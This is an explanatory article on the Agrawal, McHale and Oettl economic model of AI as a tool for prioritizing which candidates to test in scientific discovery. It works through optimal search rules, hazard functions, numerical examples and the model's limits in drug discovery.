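# AI and Scientific Discovery as Prioritized Search: The Agrawal, McHale and Oettl Model

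## Innovation as a search through combinations

The prioritized search model is an economic model of how discoveries are made and how artificial intelligence (AI) changes the process. It was developed by the economists Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, John McHale of the University of Galway and Alexander Oettl of Georgia Tech. *Artificial intelligence and scientific discovery* (2024) describes a researcher who faces an enormous number of candidates, has some way of guessing which ones will work, and pays for every test. AI improves the guesses, which moves good candidates nearer the top of the list of candidates to test. Under conditions set out in the paper, the researcher then succeeds more often and after fewer tests.

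Agrawal, McHale and Oettl take their running example from drug discovery. A protein malfunctions, and a small molecule that binds to it, as a key fits a lock, might correct the fault. Chemists can build such a molecule from N smaller elements. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), the working-paper version, simplifies the counting by treating each element as either in the molecule or out of it. One element gives two combinations, two give four, and N give 2^N. The predictive model is whatever assigns a probability of success to each combination, whether a theory, a chemist's intuition or a neural network.

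The economist Paul Romer used a child's chemistry set to show how quickly the number of possible combinations grows. N jars allow 2^N − 1 different mixtures, excluding the empty beaker. Ten jars give 1,023, few enough for a child to try them all. In a PBS interview, Romer used the roughly 100 elements of the periodic table instead, with bronze, made from copper and tin, as an example of a combination. A hundred elements give about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations, and a laboratory that tested a billion per second would need some forty trillion years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe. That figure counts only which elements are included, and chemists also vary the temperature and pressure, as Romer notes in Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*. For small organic molecules, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022), in *Superhuman Science*, cite an estimate of more than 10^60 possible structures,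 about as many as 200 in-or-out choices would give. Nobody can search all of such a space, so it matters a great deal where one looks first.

### The decline in research productivity

The interest in AI as a search tool grows out of an older puzzle about economic growth. Growth economists describe the making of new knowledge with a knowledge production function. In the form that goes back to Romer's work of 1990, and that Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, still use, it reads:

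new ideas per year = productivity × stock of existing ideas × number of researchers

In symbols, Ȧ = ωAS, where A is the stock of ideas and S is the number of researchers. A appears on the right because researchers build on what others have found. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of ωS, so research productivity, ω, is the growth rate of ideas divided by the number of researchers. With 1,000 researchers and ω = 0.00002, knowledge grows by 2% a year for as long as ω stays constant.

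In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research productivity was falling across the industries, products and firms they studied. Sustaining Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues (2017) estimated that research productivity in the US economy as a whole had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5% a year. Most of that decline came from a 23-fold rise in research effort. Their measure of new ideas, the growth of total factor productivity (output that extra labor and capital do not explain), fell by slightly less than half.

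The severity of this decline depends on how research productivity is measured. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a proportional improvement, so equal absolute gains each year appear as a decline. An OECD essay illustrates the dispute with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from around 100 bushels to around 150. The growth rate therefore fell from 1.5% to 1.0%, which is a one-third drop in research productivity on the Bloom measure. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that new ideas per researcher can rise while ω falls, and give semiconductors as an example.

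In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) find that patents per unit of research input are increasing among the US firms in their data, while the average growth that remains after controlling for patents has declined. This evidence is not conclusive, because patents are an imperfect count of ideas. But if they are right, finding ideas has not become less productive, and there is less reason to expect faster growth from a tool that speeds it up.

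Agrawal and colleagues accept the decline and explain part of it by a shift in research toward problems where theory and intuition are poor guides. Physics in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave inventors theories that predicted what would work before anyone built it. Many of today's hard problems are in biology, such as which molecule binds to which protein or how a chain of amino acids folds, and Agrawal and colleagues see no comparable theory there. Intuition also helps little when changing one component alters the effect of all the others. Chemistry is an intermediate case, because the physical laws can be used in principle but nobody can work through them for every possible molecule.

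This explanation is plausible, but other economists blame the exhaustion of easy discoveries or the growing "burden of knowledge" that researchers must absorb before reaching the frontier. Agrawal and colleagues do not test their explanation against these. It also fits chip-making less well than some other fields, because research productivity fell steeply there even though the underlying physics is well understood.

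### The first model: recombining ideas

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2018) puts combinations of existing knowledge inside the knowledge production function. Martin Weitzman had already built a model of "recombinant growth" in 1998 on the idea that new knowledge comes from recombining old knowledge. In his model, possible new ideas multiply so fast that growth becomes limited by the capacity to work through them. Mainstream growth theory had made little use of recombination. Its models continued to multiply the stock of ideas by the number of researchers, without describing what the researchers do with the ideas.

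In the 2018 model, a researcher has access to only A^φ of the A existing ideas, with φ between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, that means 10 ideas out of 100, but only 100 out of 10,000, so the share within reach shrinks as knowledge grows. This is the burden of knowledge in mathematical form. From the ideas within reach the researcher can form Z = 2^(A^φ) combinations, most of them worthless. The flow of discoveries is then

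Ȧ = β × S^λ × (Z^θ − 1) / θ

The most important parameter for AI is θ, which is roughly the percentage by which discoveries rise when the number of possible combinations rises by one percent. As θ approaches zero, the last factor shrinks to the natural logarithm of Z, which is only 0.69 × A^φ, and the formula becomes a standard one from growth theory. Agrawal and colleagues connect this case with purely local search. Someone who starts from a combination that works and changes one component at a time examines a number of variants proportional to what they know. A positive θ means searching further into the space of combinations, which is hard when the effect of each component depends on many others.

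| Parameter | Meaning | Effect of a rise on growth |
|---|---|---|
| φ | how much existing knowledge one researcher can reach | permanent |
| θ | how far discoveries keep up with the number of combinations | temporary |
| β | general ease of discovery | temporary |
| λ | how little researchers duplicate each other's discoveries | permanent |

With 100 ideas and φ = 0.5, Z = 2^10 = 1,024. Better prediction raises the last factor in the formula from 6.9 when θ is zero to 10 when θ is 0.1 and 15 when θ is 0.2. Increasing θ from zero to 0.1 therefore raises the flow of new ideas by 44% with the same researchers and the same stock of knowledge. With φ = 0.6, the same increase in θ raises the factor from 11 to 20, a gain of 82%, so better prediction helps more when researchers can reach more knowledge. It also makes teamwork more productive. With φ = 0.5, two researchers who can each reach 10 different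 ideas can pool 20, and at θ = 0.1 their factor is 30, compared with a total of 20 if they work separately.

How long the gain lasts depends on how θ changes as A grows. Agrawal and colleagues assume that it drifts back towards zero, because the combinatorial explosion eventually overwhelms any discovery technology. The long-run growth rate is then λn/(1 − φ), where n is the population growth rate, and it does not depend on θ. With n at 1%, λ at 1 and φ at 0.5, the economy eventually grows at 2% a year, however good the predictions were earlier. If AI helped researchers find relevant papers and so raised φ to 0.6, long-run growth would rise to 2.5%.

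Suppose instead that θ stays at 0.1 permanently, with φ at 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers. As the stock grows from 100 ideas to 400, the growth rate of ideas falls by a quarter. By 2,500 ideas the rate is above its starting level, and by 10,000 it is ten times that level, after which it rises without limit. The formula allows either future. Agrawal and colleagues chose the one with bounded growth because unbounded growth would make any reasonable growth model break down, and in 2026 they remarked that it is "trivial to produce explosive growth rates in models of combinatorial search". So the 2018 model cannot be used to predict whether AI will bring runaway growth. It is more useful for separating AI's effect on how much knowledge a researcher can access from its effect on prediction.

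### From ideas to designs

The 2024 model drops the growth equation and changes the kind of space the researcher searches. An idea space holds all the ways to combine existing ideas. A design space holds the concrete candidates that someone could build and test for one given problem. Metal-organic frameworks, the porous crystals behind the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, show the difference. In Agrawal and colleagues' account, Richard Robson combined the structure of diamond with the attraction between ions and molecules to arrive at the idea of a new kind of material. That step in idea space opened up a vast range of possible frameworks, each pairing particular metal ions with particular molecules. Choosing among them is a search in a design space. Romer's chemistry set is also a design space, since its jars hold chemicals rather than ideas.

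Agrawal and colleagues made this move because of how laboratories were using AI. They wrote in 2023 that a model of combining ideas might suit AI that came close to human-like general intelligence. The tools then in use were narrow and ranked or proposed molecules, amino-acid sequences or lines of code within a space that somebody had already defined. Such spaces also tend to come with data from earlier successes and failures on related designs, which can be used to train a predictive model.

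A fixed search space makes the economics more definite, with a list of candidates, a cost per test and a prize for success. But it also removes the feedback found in the 2018 model, where every new idea enlarges the space for the next researcher. In the 2024 model, a search ends when the researcher succeeds or gives up, and the model doesn't produce a growth rate.

The premise about narrow tools quickly became dated. By March 2026, Agrawal and colleagues credited large language models with "impressive powers of combination" with ideas, and their newer model restores the idea space as one of four stages of research. Their working assumption is that human judgment will remain indispensable for the next ten years or so, but they do not rule out that AI will eventually match it.

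### Earlier models of search

Economists had long treated research as a search. In the simplest version, which Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz used in 1980, spending on research and development gives a constant chance of success in each period. If the chance is 5% a year, the expected wait is 20 years, and a search that continues indefinitely is certain to succeed. This version doesn't specify how spending produces the chance of success, so it has no way to include the effect of better predictions. In the 2024 model, the chance comes from the predictive model and falls as the researcher works down the list, and the search may end without a success.

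In 1997, Samuel Kortum instead modeled research as a series of draws from a known distribution of technologies, where only the best draw so far counts. Records get harder to beat, so steady exponential growth requires ever more draws. In his model, it also requires a distribution with a thick tail, where extremely good outcomes are not too rare. Charles Jones, in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, found that the thick tail is unnecessary when the draws are combinations of ingredients. With a thin-tailed distribution such as the exponential, the best of n draws grows only with the logarithm of n. But if the draws are all the combinations of N ingredients, then n is 2^N and its logarithm is proportional to N, so the best draw improves as fast as the number of ingredients grows.

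Agrawal and colleagues call Jones's model ingenious but object that it depends on evaluating every combination. With 100 ingredients, that would take about 1.3 × 10^30 tests, more than any laboratory could run. A researcher who tests every combination also gains nothing from an AI that predicts which to try first, because they will find the best one in any order. The model can explain how growth might be sustained over the long run, but it cannot put a value on a better ranking. That requires a model in which tests are costly and researchers have a reason to stop.

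In 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as the "invention of a method of invention", meaning a technology that produces further inventions. Agrawal and colleagues put AI in this class because the same general method of building predictive models can guide the search for drugs, materials and proteins, and so can change the knowledge production function itself.

The model developed over several papers. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* appeared as a working paper in 2018 and a book chapter in 2019. *Superhuman Science*, released as a Brookings working paper in April 2022 and published in the *Journal of Evolutionary Economics* in November 2023, introduced costly tests and a curve showing the probability of success at each rank in the list. The prioritized search paper, released by the National Bureau of Economic Research in August 2023 and published in *Research Policy* in June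 2024, replaced that curve with a more general one, the hazard function. *AI in Science*, from March 2026, places the search for designs within a longer process that starts with a research question and ends with a test.

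## How a ranked list becomes a chance of discovery

In the prioritized search model, the innovator cares only about average profit, and only the first success earns a prize. Agrawal and colleagues set the prize at 1 and express the cost of a test, c, as a fraction of that prize. If a drug would earn $200 million and testing one candidate costs $10 million, c is 0.05. Each candidate has a predicted probability of success, q, and a test settles whether the candidate works.

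The most profitable plan is to rank the candidates from the highest q to the lowest, test them in that order as long as q is at least c, and stop at the first success. At c = 0.05, testing a candidate with q = 0.08 gains 0.03 on average, while testing one with q = 0.04 loses 0.01. The last rank worth testing is the maximum search length, z*, which the innovator reaches only if every earlier test fails.

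### Weitzman's boxes

Martin Weitzman proved a more general version of this rule in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), two decades before his work on recombinant growth. He imagined Pandora in front of several closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown reward, and she knows only how likely each possible reward is. Opening a box costs money and may take time. She has to decide which box to open next and when to stop, and she keeps only the best reward she has found.

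Comparing every possible plan quickly becomes impractical, since even ten boxes can be opened in 3.6 million orders. Weitzman's solution gives each box a single number, its reservation price. This is the guaranteed reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between keeping it and paying to open the box. She would open the box if her guaranteed reward were smaller, but not if it were larger. She should always open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once her best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Each reservation price depends only on its own box, so each added box requires just one more calculation of the same kind.

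The resulting order can start with an option that is worth less on its own than a later one. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long to develop, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 on average and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the firm should start with omega, because a saving of 240 would make alpha unnecessary. Omega's reservation price is about 58, and alpha's is about 56. Starting with omega adds little here, raising the value of the whole plan from 55.9 to 56.3.

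The baseline model of prioritized search is much simpler. Every box holds either the prize of 1 or nothing, and every box costs c to open. A guaranteed reward y is then exactly as good as opening the box when

y = q × 1 + (1 − q) × y − c, which gives y = 1 − c/q

This reservation price rises with q, so the innovator can rank candidates by probability, although unequal prizes, as with alpha and omega, would change that. The reservation price is negative when q is below c, so giving up is then better than testing. It is always below 1, so the innovator stops after winning the prize. With c = 0.05, candidates with q of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 have reservation prices of 0.8, 0.5 and 0. Weitzman notes that people looking for a lost object should follow the same rule and search next wherever the chance of finding it per dollar is highest.

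In 2022, Agrawal and colleagues gave a short proof for boxes that hold either a success or a failure, by comparing two boxes at a time. When prizes and costs are equal, the proof only requires counting tests. If two candidates have q of 0.10 and 0.05, the chance that at least one works is 14.5% in either order. But an innovator who starts with the better candidate needs a second test 90% of the time, compared with 95% when starting with the worse one. Swapping any two neighbors that are out of order therefore saves money on average, until the list runs from highest q to lowest.

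### Survival, discovery and profit

Agrawal and colleagues take the next steps from survival analysis, the statistical study of how long patients live or machines run. In their version, a search "survives" each failed test, and a discovery ends it. The hazard function, h(z), is the probability that the candidate at rank z succeeds, given that every higher-ranked candidate failed. In the baseline model, this equals the q at that rank, as long as a failure doesn't change the predictions for the remaining candidates.

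The survival probability, S(z), is the chance that the first z tests all fail:

S(z) = (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − q_z)

The search ends empty-handed only if all z* tests fail, so the chance of discovery is

F = 1 − S(z*)

The expected number of tests, D, also follows from S. The first test always takes place. The second takes place only if the first fails, which has probability S(1), and the third only if the first two fail, which has probability S(2). Adding up these chances gives

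D = 1 + S(1) + S(2) + … + S(z* − 1)

Expected profit is the chance of winning the prize minus the expected cost of testing:

profit = F − cD

Multiplying each test's average gain, q − c, by the chance that the search reaches that test, then adding up the results, gives the same profit. Every test beyond z* would add a negative number, so z* is the right place to stop.

### A worked example

Suppose there are ten candidates and c is 0.05. Without AI, the probabilities run from 0.10 down to 0.01 in steps of 0.01. With AI, they are 0.25, 0.15, 0.08, 0.03, 0.015, 0.010, 0.006, 0.004, 0.003 and 0.002. Each list adds up to 0.55. The probabilities here and in later examples are illustrative, not estimates from a real search. Only the formulas come from Agrawal and colleagues.

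| Rank | q without AI | Chance that all tests so far fail | q with AI | Chance that all tests so far fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 90.0% | 0.25 | 75.0% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 81.9% | 0.15 | 63.8% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 75.3% | 0.08 | 58.7% (stop) |
| 4 | 0.07 | 70.1% | 0.03 | 56.9% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 65.9% | 0.015 | 56.0% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 62.6% (stop) | 0.010 | 55.5% |

Without AI, the innovator tests up to six candidates. The chance of discovery is 37.4%, the expected number of tests is 4.83, and profit is 0.374 − 0.05 × 4.83 = 0.133. The sixth candidate's q equals c, so testing it adds 3.3 percentage points to the chance of discovery but nothing to profit.

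With AI, the innovator stops after at most three tests. The chance of discovery rises to 41.4%, the expected number of tests falls by half to 2.39, and profit more than doubles to 0.294. About three quarters of the extra profit comes from spending less on tests, and the rest comes from the higher chance of success.

### The condition for "better, faster, cheaper" innovation

Agrawal and colleagues give a condition under which an improved predictive model makes innovation "better, faster, cheaper", meaning that it is more likely to succeed, takes fewer tests and costs less. They state the condition using the cumulative hazard, −ln S(z), which is close to the sum of the q's down to rank z when the probabilities are small. In the example without AI, the sum over six ranks is 0.45 and the exact cumulative hazard is 0.469.

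The condition is that AI raises the cumulative hazard at every rank from 1 to z*, so after any number of tests up to the old limit, an innovator with AI is more likely to have found a success. If the limit stays at z*, the three results follow from the formulas. S(z*) is lower, so F is higher. Every term in D after the first is lower, so the search is shorter on average. Because F rises and D falls, profit must rise.

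The condition can hold even if AI lowers q at some ranks. In the worked example, q is the same with and without AI at rank 3 and lower with AI from rank 4 onward, but the large gains at the first two ranks outweigh the later losses. If the innovator with AI were willing to run six tests, as before, the chance of discovery would be 44.5%, the expected number of tests would be 4.10 and profit would be 0.240.

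But the innovator will change the limit if another one is more profitable. Stopping after three tests lowers the chance of discovery by about 3 percentage points but raises profit from 0.240 to 0.294. The new limit, which Agrawal and colleagues write as z**, can be lower or higher than z*. When it differs from z*, the condition no longer guarantees all three results.

The condition still guarantees higher profit, because the innovator could always have kept the old limit. In their 2022 paper, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that they could not be definitive about the effect on the value of a sequential search, because its expected length might increase. That caution seems unnecessary when the condition holds, since an innovator would choose a longer search only if the extra tests were worth their cost.

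AI is less certain to make innovation faster. Suppose it improves the ranking only modestly, so that the top seven candidates have success probabilities of 0.11, 0.095, 0.085, 0.075, 0.065, 0.055 and 0.05, with the remaining 0.015 shared among the last three. A seventh test is now worthwhile. The chance of discovery rises to 42.8% and profit to 0.160, but innovation does not get faster, because the expected number of tests also rises, from 4.83 to 5.35.

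### Why better predictions should meet the condition

Agrawal and colleagues assume that a better predictive model raises the probabilities near the top of the list. They expect the hazard function to "swivel" clockwise, with higher values at the top ranks and lower values further down, but they do not derive the condition from a theory of how AI learns. The order of the candidates may also change. AI could put a molecule first that a chemist would have ranked in the thousands.

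Forecasting research offers a reason to expect this pattern. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a forecaster calibrated if events given a probability of p happen with frequency p. A forecaster who always gives the long-run average can be calibrated without helping anyone choose what to test. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore argue for forecasts that are as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. They write about quantities such as temperature, where a sharp forecast gives a narrow range. For a candidate that either works or doesn't, a sharp forecast is a probability close to 0 or 1.

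If 10 of 1,000 candidate molecules work, the probabilities from any calibrated model should add up to about 10, because the number that work does not depend on the model. A model that cannot distinguish between the candidates gives each a probability of 1%, while a perfect model gives the 10 that work 100% and the rest zero. A better model therefore cannot raise every probability. If it raises some, it must lower others.

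In 2022, Agrawal and colleagues described the path between these two extremes with a formula. With N candidates, of which G work, the probability at rank r is

p = 1 / (1 + K × e^(β(r − G − 1))), where K = (N − G)/G

The parameter β measures how good the predictions are. For 1,000 candidates and 10 successes, the top candidate's probability of success is 1% when β is 0, about 7% when β is 0.2 and 60% when β is 0.5. When β is between its extremes, the probabilities don't add up to exactly G, the number of successes. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl show how a small constant at every rank would correct the total, but they leave it out because it is negligible in a large search space.

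Concentrating the same total probability in fewer candidates also raises the chance of discovery. Two candidates with q = 0.20 give a 36% chance of at least one success, while a single candidate with q = 0.40 gives 40% and needs only one test. The difference of 4 percentage points is the chance that both candidates work, which adds nothing because two successes are worth no more than one.

This argument is strongest when AI adds to what researchers already know. Suppose a chemist gives each of 100 molecules a 10% chance of success, and AI then divides them into 20 with a 42% chance and 80 with a 2% chance. The expected number of successes is still 10, but the first 20 tests now have 8.4 expected successes instead of 2. Dividing groups in this way can never reduce the expected number of successes at the top of the list. If AI replaces the chemist's judgment instead, it may miss something the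 chemist knew, so the condition could fail at some ranks even if the AI's predictions are better on average.

The argument also fails if the AI is overconfident. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.08 to its top three candidates and less than 0.05 to the rest, but the true probabilities are the same as without AI. The innovator stops after three tests and expects a profit of 0.294. The actual chance of discovery is 24.7% and the actual expected profit is 0.111, less than the 0.133 expected without AI.

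### When AI raises profit but lowers the chance of discovery

Even a calibrated improvement that meets the condition can make discovery less likely. Suppose AI finds one outstanding candidate and gives the ten candidates probabilities of 0.30, 0.045, 0.04, 0.035, 0.03, 0.028, 0.025, 0.02, 0.017 and 0.01. The total is still 0.55, and the cumulative hazard is higher than without AI at each of the first six ranks. But at a cost of 0.05 per test, only the first candidate is now worth testing, so the innovator gives up if it fails.

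| Predictions | Maximum number of tests | Chance of discovery | Expected number of tests | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6 | 37.4% | 4.83 | 0.133 |
| AI, main example | 3 | 41.4% | 2.39 | 0.294 |
| AI, modest improvement | 7 | 42.8% | 5.35 | 0.160 |
| AI, one outstanding candidate | 1 | 30.0% | 1.00 | 0.250 |

Profit nearly doubles, from 0.133 to 0.250, while the chance of discovery falls from 37.4% to 30%. The innovator uses the AI's predictions to identify the best bet, then stops early because they also show that none of the other candidates is worth its cost. If the innovator had continued through six candidates, the chance of discovery would have risen to 41.6%.

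Agrawal and colleagues present this case as a possibility but don't estimate how common it is. When the new limit is lower than the old one, the chance of discovery rises only if the new cumulative hazard at the new limit exceeds the old cumulative hazard at the old limit. Here the new value is 0.357 and the old value is 0.469, so the chance falls.

The savings on tests more than make up for the innovator's lower chance of discovery, but other people can still be worse off. Patients may value a new drug at more than they pay for it, and Agrawal and colleagues point out that a success on one problem can show other researchers how to approach related ones. The innovator receives the prize of 1 and ignores these wider benefits when deciding whether to run another test.

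Suppose a discovery is worth W to society, including the innovator's prize. Society's net benefit is then W × F − cD. With the figures for one outstanding candidate, society is better off without the AI if W is more than about 2.6. At W = 4, the AI lowers the net benefit from 1.26 to 1.15.

The loss comes from the innovator's decision to stop testing, and a subsidy for testing could reverse it. If a subsidy cut the innovator's cost per test from 0.05 to 0.028, the innovator would again be willing to test six candidates. Society's net benefit at W = 4, after subtracting the full cost of the tests, would then be 1.45, higher than without AI. A fall in the real cost of testing would also help. At c = 0.02, the innovator would test up to nine candidates without AI and eight with it, and AI would raise the chance of discovery from 42.9% to 44.2%.

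## What the model assumes, and what changes without it

The baseline model assumes that somebody has already defined the candidates and the goal, every success earns the same prize, tests are always right, and a failure doesn't change the predictions for the remaining candidates. Agrawal and colleagues relax most of these assumptions, some with equations and others only in outline.

### The Hassabis hypothesis

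Agrawal and colleagues name the main testable claim of their model after Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, now part of Google. The Hassabis hypothesis is that access to AI-based predictive models will increase scientific discovery and innovation. Hassabis has listed three features that make a problem suitable for AI:

- a search space with too many combinations to test them all
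- a clear objective for training the predictive model
- enough data to train it, or a way to simulate such data

Agrawal and colleagues add a fourth condition, that existing methods are poor at predicting what will work. If a theory already guarantees that one of the top two candidates works, even a perfect AI can save only one test.

The hypothesis, then, is that many problems meet all four conditions. Agrawal and colleagues cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence, as a proof of concept. They leave open whether it was "a fluke or a harbinger", and one success cannot show how many similar problems exist. AlphaFold is also only indirect evidence for prioritized search, because it predicts the shape of a given protein rather than choosing which candidate to test.

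The conditions exclude a lot of science. Someone has to choose a question and decide what counts as success before candidates can be ranked. In their 2026 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues note that a good idea may have to be simple, easy to interpret and consistent with existing theories. They expect scientists to need judgment to recognize such an idea, and these criteria are hard to turn into an objective for training a model.

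AI can still help at this stage by helping people find new hypotheses, rather than by ranking a list. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who started from the fact that a defendant's appearance strongly predicts whether a judge will order detention before trial. An algorithm altered mug shots to make release more likely, and people then described what had changed, noting that the faces looked better groomed and fuller. Researchers would have been unlikely to spot the link between fuller faces and release by looking through the photographs, so it probably wouldn't have been on any list of hypotheses to test.

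### Unequal prizes

If a success is worth v instead of 1, a candidate's reservation price becomes

y = v − c/q

With c = 0.1, a candidate with a 25% chance of a prize of 4 has a reservation price of 3.6, while one with a 50% chance of a prize of 2 has a reservation price of 1.8. Both are worth 1 on average before the cost of the test, but the innovator should test the riskier one first.

As with Weitzman's two technologies, an innovator who wins the larger prize, 4, doesn't need to run the other test, but one who wins 2 first should still pay to try for 4. Starting with the riskier candidate therefore saves a test 25% of the time, which raises expected profit from 1.55 to 1.575.

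The same holds for any two candidates with equal expected value. If the expected value is m = q × v, the reservation price is v × (1 − c/m), which rises with v as long as m is greater than c. When expected values differ, a candidate with a higher prize and a lower probability does not always go first, although Agrawal and colleagues conclude in an appendix to the working paper that it does. At c = 0.1, a candidate with a 5% chance of a prize of 2.1 has a reservation price of only 0.1, so it should come after the candidate with a 50% chance of 2.

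Agrawal and colleagues show that their formulas for the chance of discovery and the expected number of tests still hold when the innovator ranks candidates by reservation price. But the condition for "better, faster, cheaper" innovation becomes a poor guide to profit, because it doesn't depend on how much each success is worth. Suppose one candidate has a 50% chance of a prize of 1, and a long shot has a 0.5% chance of a prize of 10. If each test costs c = 0.1, the long shot is not worth testing. If AI raises its probability to 4%, its reservation price becomes 7.5 and the innovator tests it first. The chance that the first test succeeds then falls from 50% to 4%, so the condition fails. The expected number of tests rises from 1 to 1.96, but expected profit also rises, from 0.40 to 0.68.

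### Related candidates

Weitzman proved his rule for boxes whose contents are independent of each other. Molecules are not independent, and AI can make predictions about untested ones only because they resemble tested ones. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge the difference in a footnote and respond that the innovator takes the predictions as given. They add that the innovator could also update the predictions after each failure and rerank the remaining candidates.

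Re-ranking helps, but it doesn't always produce the best order. Suppose the world could be in any of 12 equally likely states, and each of four candidates succeeds in some of them.

| Candidate | States in which it succeeds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| G | 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 | 42% |
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 33% |
| B | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 33% |
| C | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 33% |

G is the most likely candidate to succeed. If it fails, seven states remain. C succeeds in three of them and A and B in two each, so C is now the best choice. This search takes 2.08 tests on average, compared with 2.25 for the order G, A, B, C without re-ranking. But testing A, B and C in turn, without G, takes only 2.00. Starting with G is a mistake because its successes overlap with those of the other candidates, so all three are still needed to cover the remaining states.

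The stopping rule can fail too. At c = 0.45, no candidate has a probability of success as high as the cost of a test, so the baseline rule is to give up immediately. But testing A, B and C in turn always ends in success and earns an average profit of 0.10. Each failure raises the next candidate's probability of success, from 33% to 50% and then to 100%.

Computer scientists call the problem of finding the order with the fewest tests in examples like this one min-sum set cover. Bansal, Huang and Zhu (2025) explain in *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* that always testing the candidate currently most likely to succeed takes at most four times as many tests on average as the best order. No algorithm with a practical running time can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of apparently intractable problems is easy.

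Chawla and colleagues posed a more general version, with related boxes and varying rewards, in *Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2019). *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023), by Gergatsouli and Tzamos, extended Weitzman's rule to this version, with costs at most 4.43 times the lowest possible. Bansal and colleagues reduced the factor to 4 with a different algorithm. These results compare costs with those of plans that fix the order in advance and decide only when to stop. Fixing the order doesn't restrict the innovator if tests before a success reveal only that they failed, because the innovator can work out every re-ranking beforehand. It does restrict the innovator if a failed test also reveals, for example, how strongly a molecule binds.

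The guarantees also apply only to minimizing costs. An innovator wants to maximize the prize minus the costs, and Chawla and colleagues showed that no fixed factor can be guaranteed for that goal. When the prize barely exceeds the costs, a small error in the search order can eliminate all the profit.

These are worst cases. In the 12-state example, re-ranking takes only 4% more tests than the best order. In practice, an innovator who never updates the list faces a greater danger, because near-identical molecules at the top are likely to fail together.

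### Tests that can be wrong

In the baseline model, a candidate that passes its test works. Suppose instead that 5% of the candidates that don't work still pass, while all those that do work pass. The share of positive results that are correct is then

q / (q + 0.05 × (1 − q))

A positive result is right 69% of the time when q is 0.10 but only 17% of the time when q is 0.01, because at the lower q there are many more failures for each success that could pass by mistake.

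Agrawal and colleagues handle false positives by assuming a larger prize, so that a positive test is still worth 1 on average. This assumes that the share of positive results that are false is the same for every candidate. But that share rises as the innovator moves down the list, so no single adjustment can make every positive result worth 1.

In the worked example of ten candidates, suppose the search ends at the first positive result and a false positive costs the innovator 0.5, perhaps because it leads to a failed clinical trial. At c = 0.05, the lowest probability worth testing rises from 0.05 to about 0.073. Without AI, the innovator now runs at most three tests instead of six, and profit falls from 0.133 to 0.047. With AI, the limit is still three tests, and profit falls only from 0.294 to 0.241. Better predictions are therefore more valuable when tests can be wrong, provided the predictions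 identify candidates that work and not just those that will pass the test.

That proviso is serious in drug discovery, where early tests use cells or animals as stand-ins for patients. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, define the predictive validity of such a test as the correlation between its scores and the outcome that matters, such as success in human trials. In their simulations, when good candidates are rare, raising this correlation by 0.1 can matter more than screening ten, and sometimes a hundred, times as many candidates. In one simulation, four rounds of screening with correlations of 0.9 required 22 candidates for each good one found, and 9% of the selected candidates were false positives. With correlations of 0.3, it took about 739 candidates, and 52% of those selected were false positives.

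Scannell and Bosley use this to explain why the research cost of each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though screening became much cheaper. They suggest that the best disease models led to good drugs, which reduced demand for further research on those diseases and left researchers with the poorer models. Their later paper with colleagues, *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, gives antibacterial drugs as an example. Testing a few hundred compounds in live animals around 1930 was more productive than screening some ten million against isolated bacterial targets around 2000.

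This explanation competes with Agrawal and colleagues' view that research has moved into areas where theory and intuition are poor guides. If Scannell and Bosley are right, a better ranking would help much less than a better test. Their explanation is still a hypothesis, since companies rarely learn how the candidates they rejected would have performed in people. But Scannell has continued to defend it, most recently with Raminderpal Singh in *The predictive validity crisis* (2025).

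Early trial results for drugs discovered with AI are consistent with this concern. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* cites a count by Jayatunga and colleagues in which 21 of 24 such drugs succeeded in phase I, above the industry standard. In phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to what the trials measure. Phase I mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body processes it, while phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. AI may therefore have improved the molecules without improving the choice of targets. But the evidence is weak, because ten results are compatible with a true phase II success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

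### Testing in order to learn

An innovator may also test a candidate to learn about the others. Suppose that one of five molecules has a 40% chance of working and the other four have none, but nobody knows which is which. Each molecule then has an 8% chance of success. At c = 0.05, testing them one after another takes 4.2 tests and earns a profit of 0.19 on average. Now add a sixth molecule that cannot work, but whose test would reveal which of the five is the promising one. Testing the sixth molecule and then the promising one takes two tests and earns 0.30 on average, so the sixth should be tested first even though it has no chance of success.

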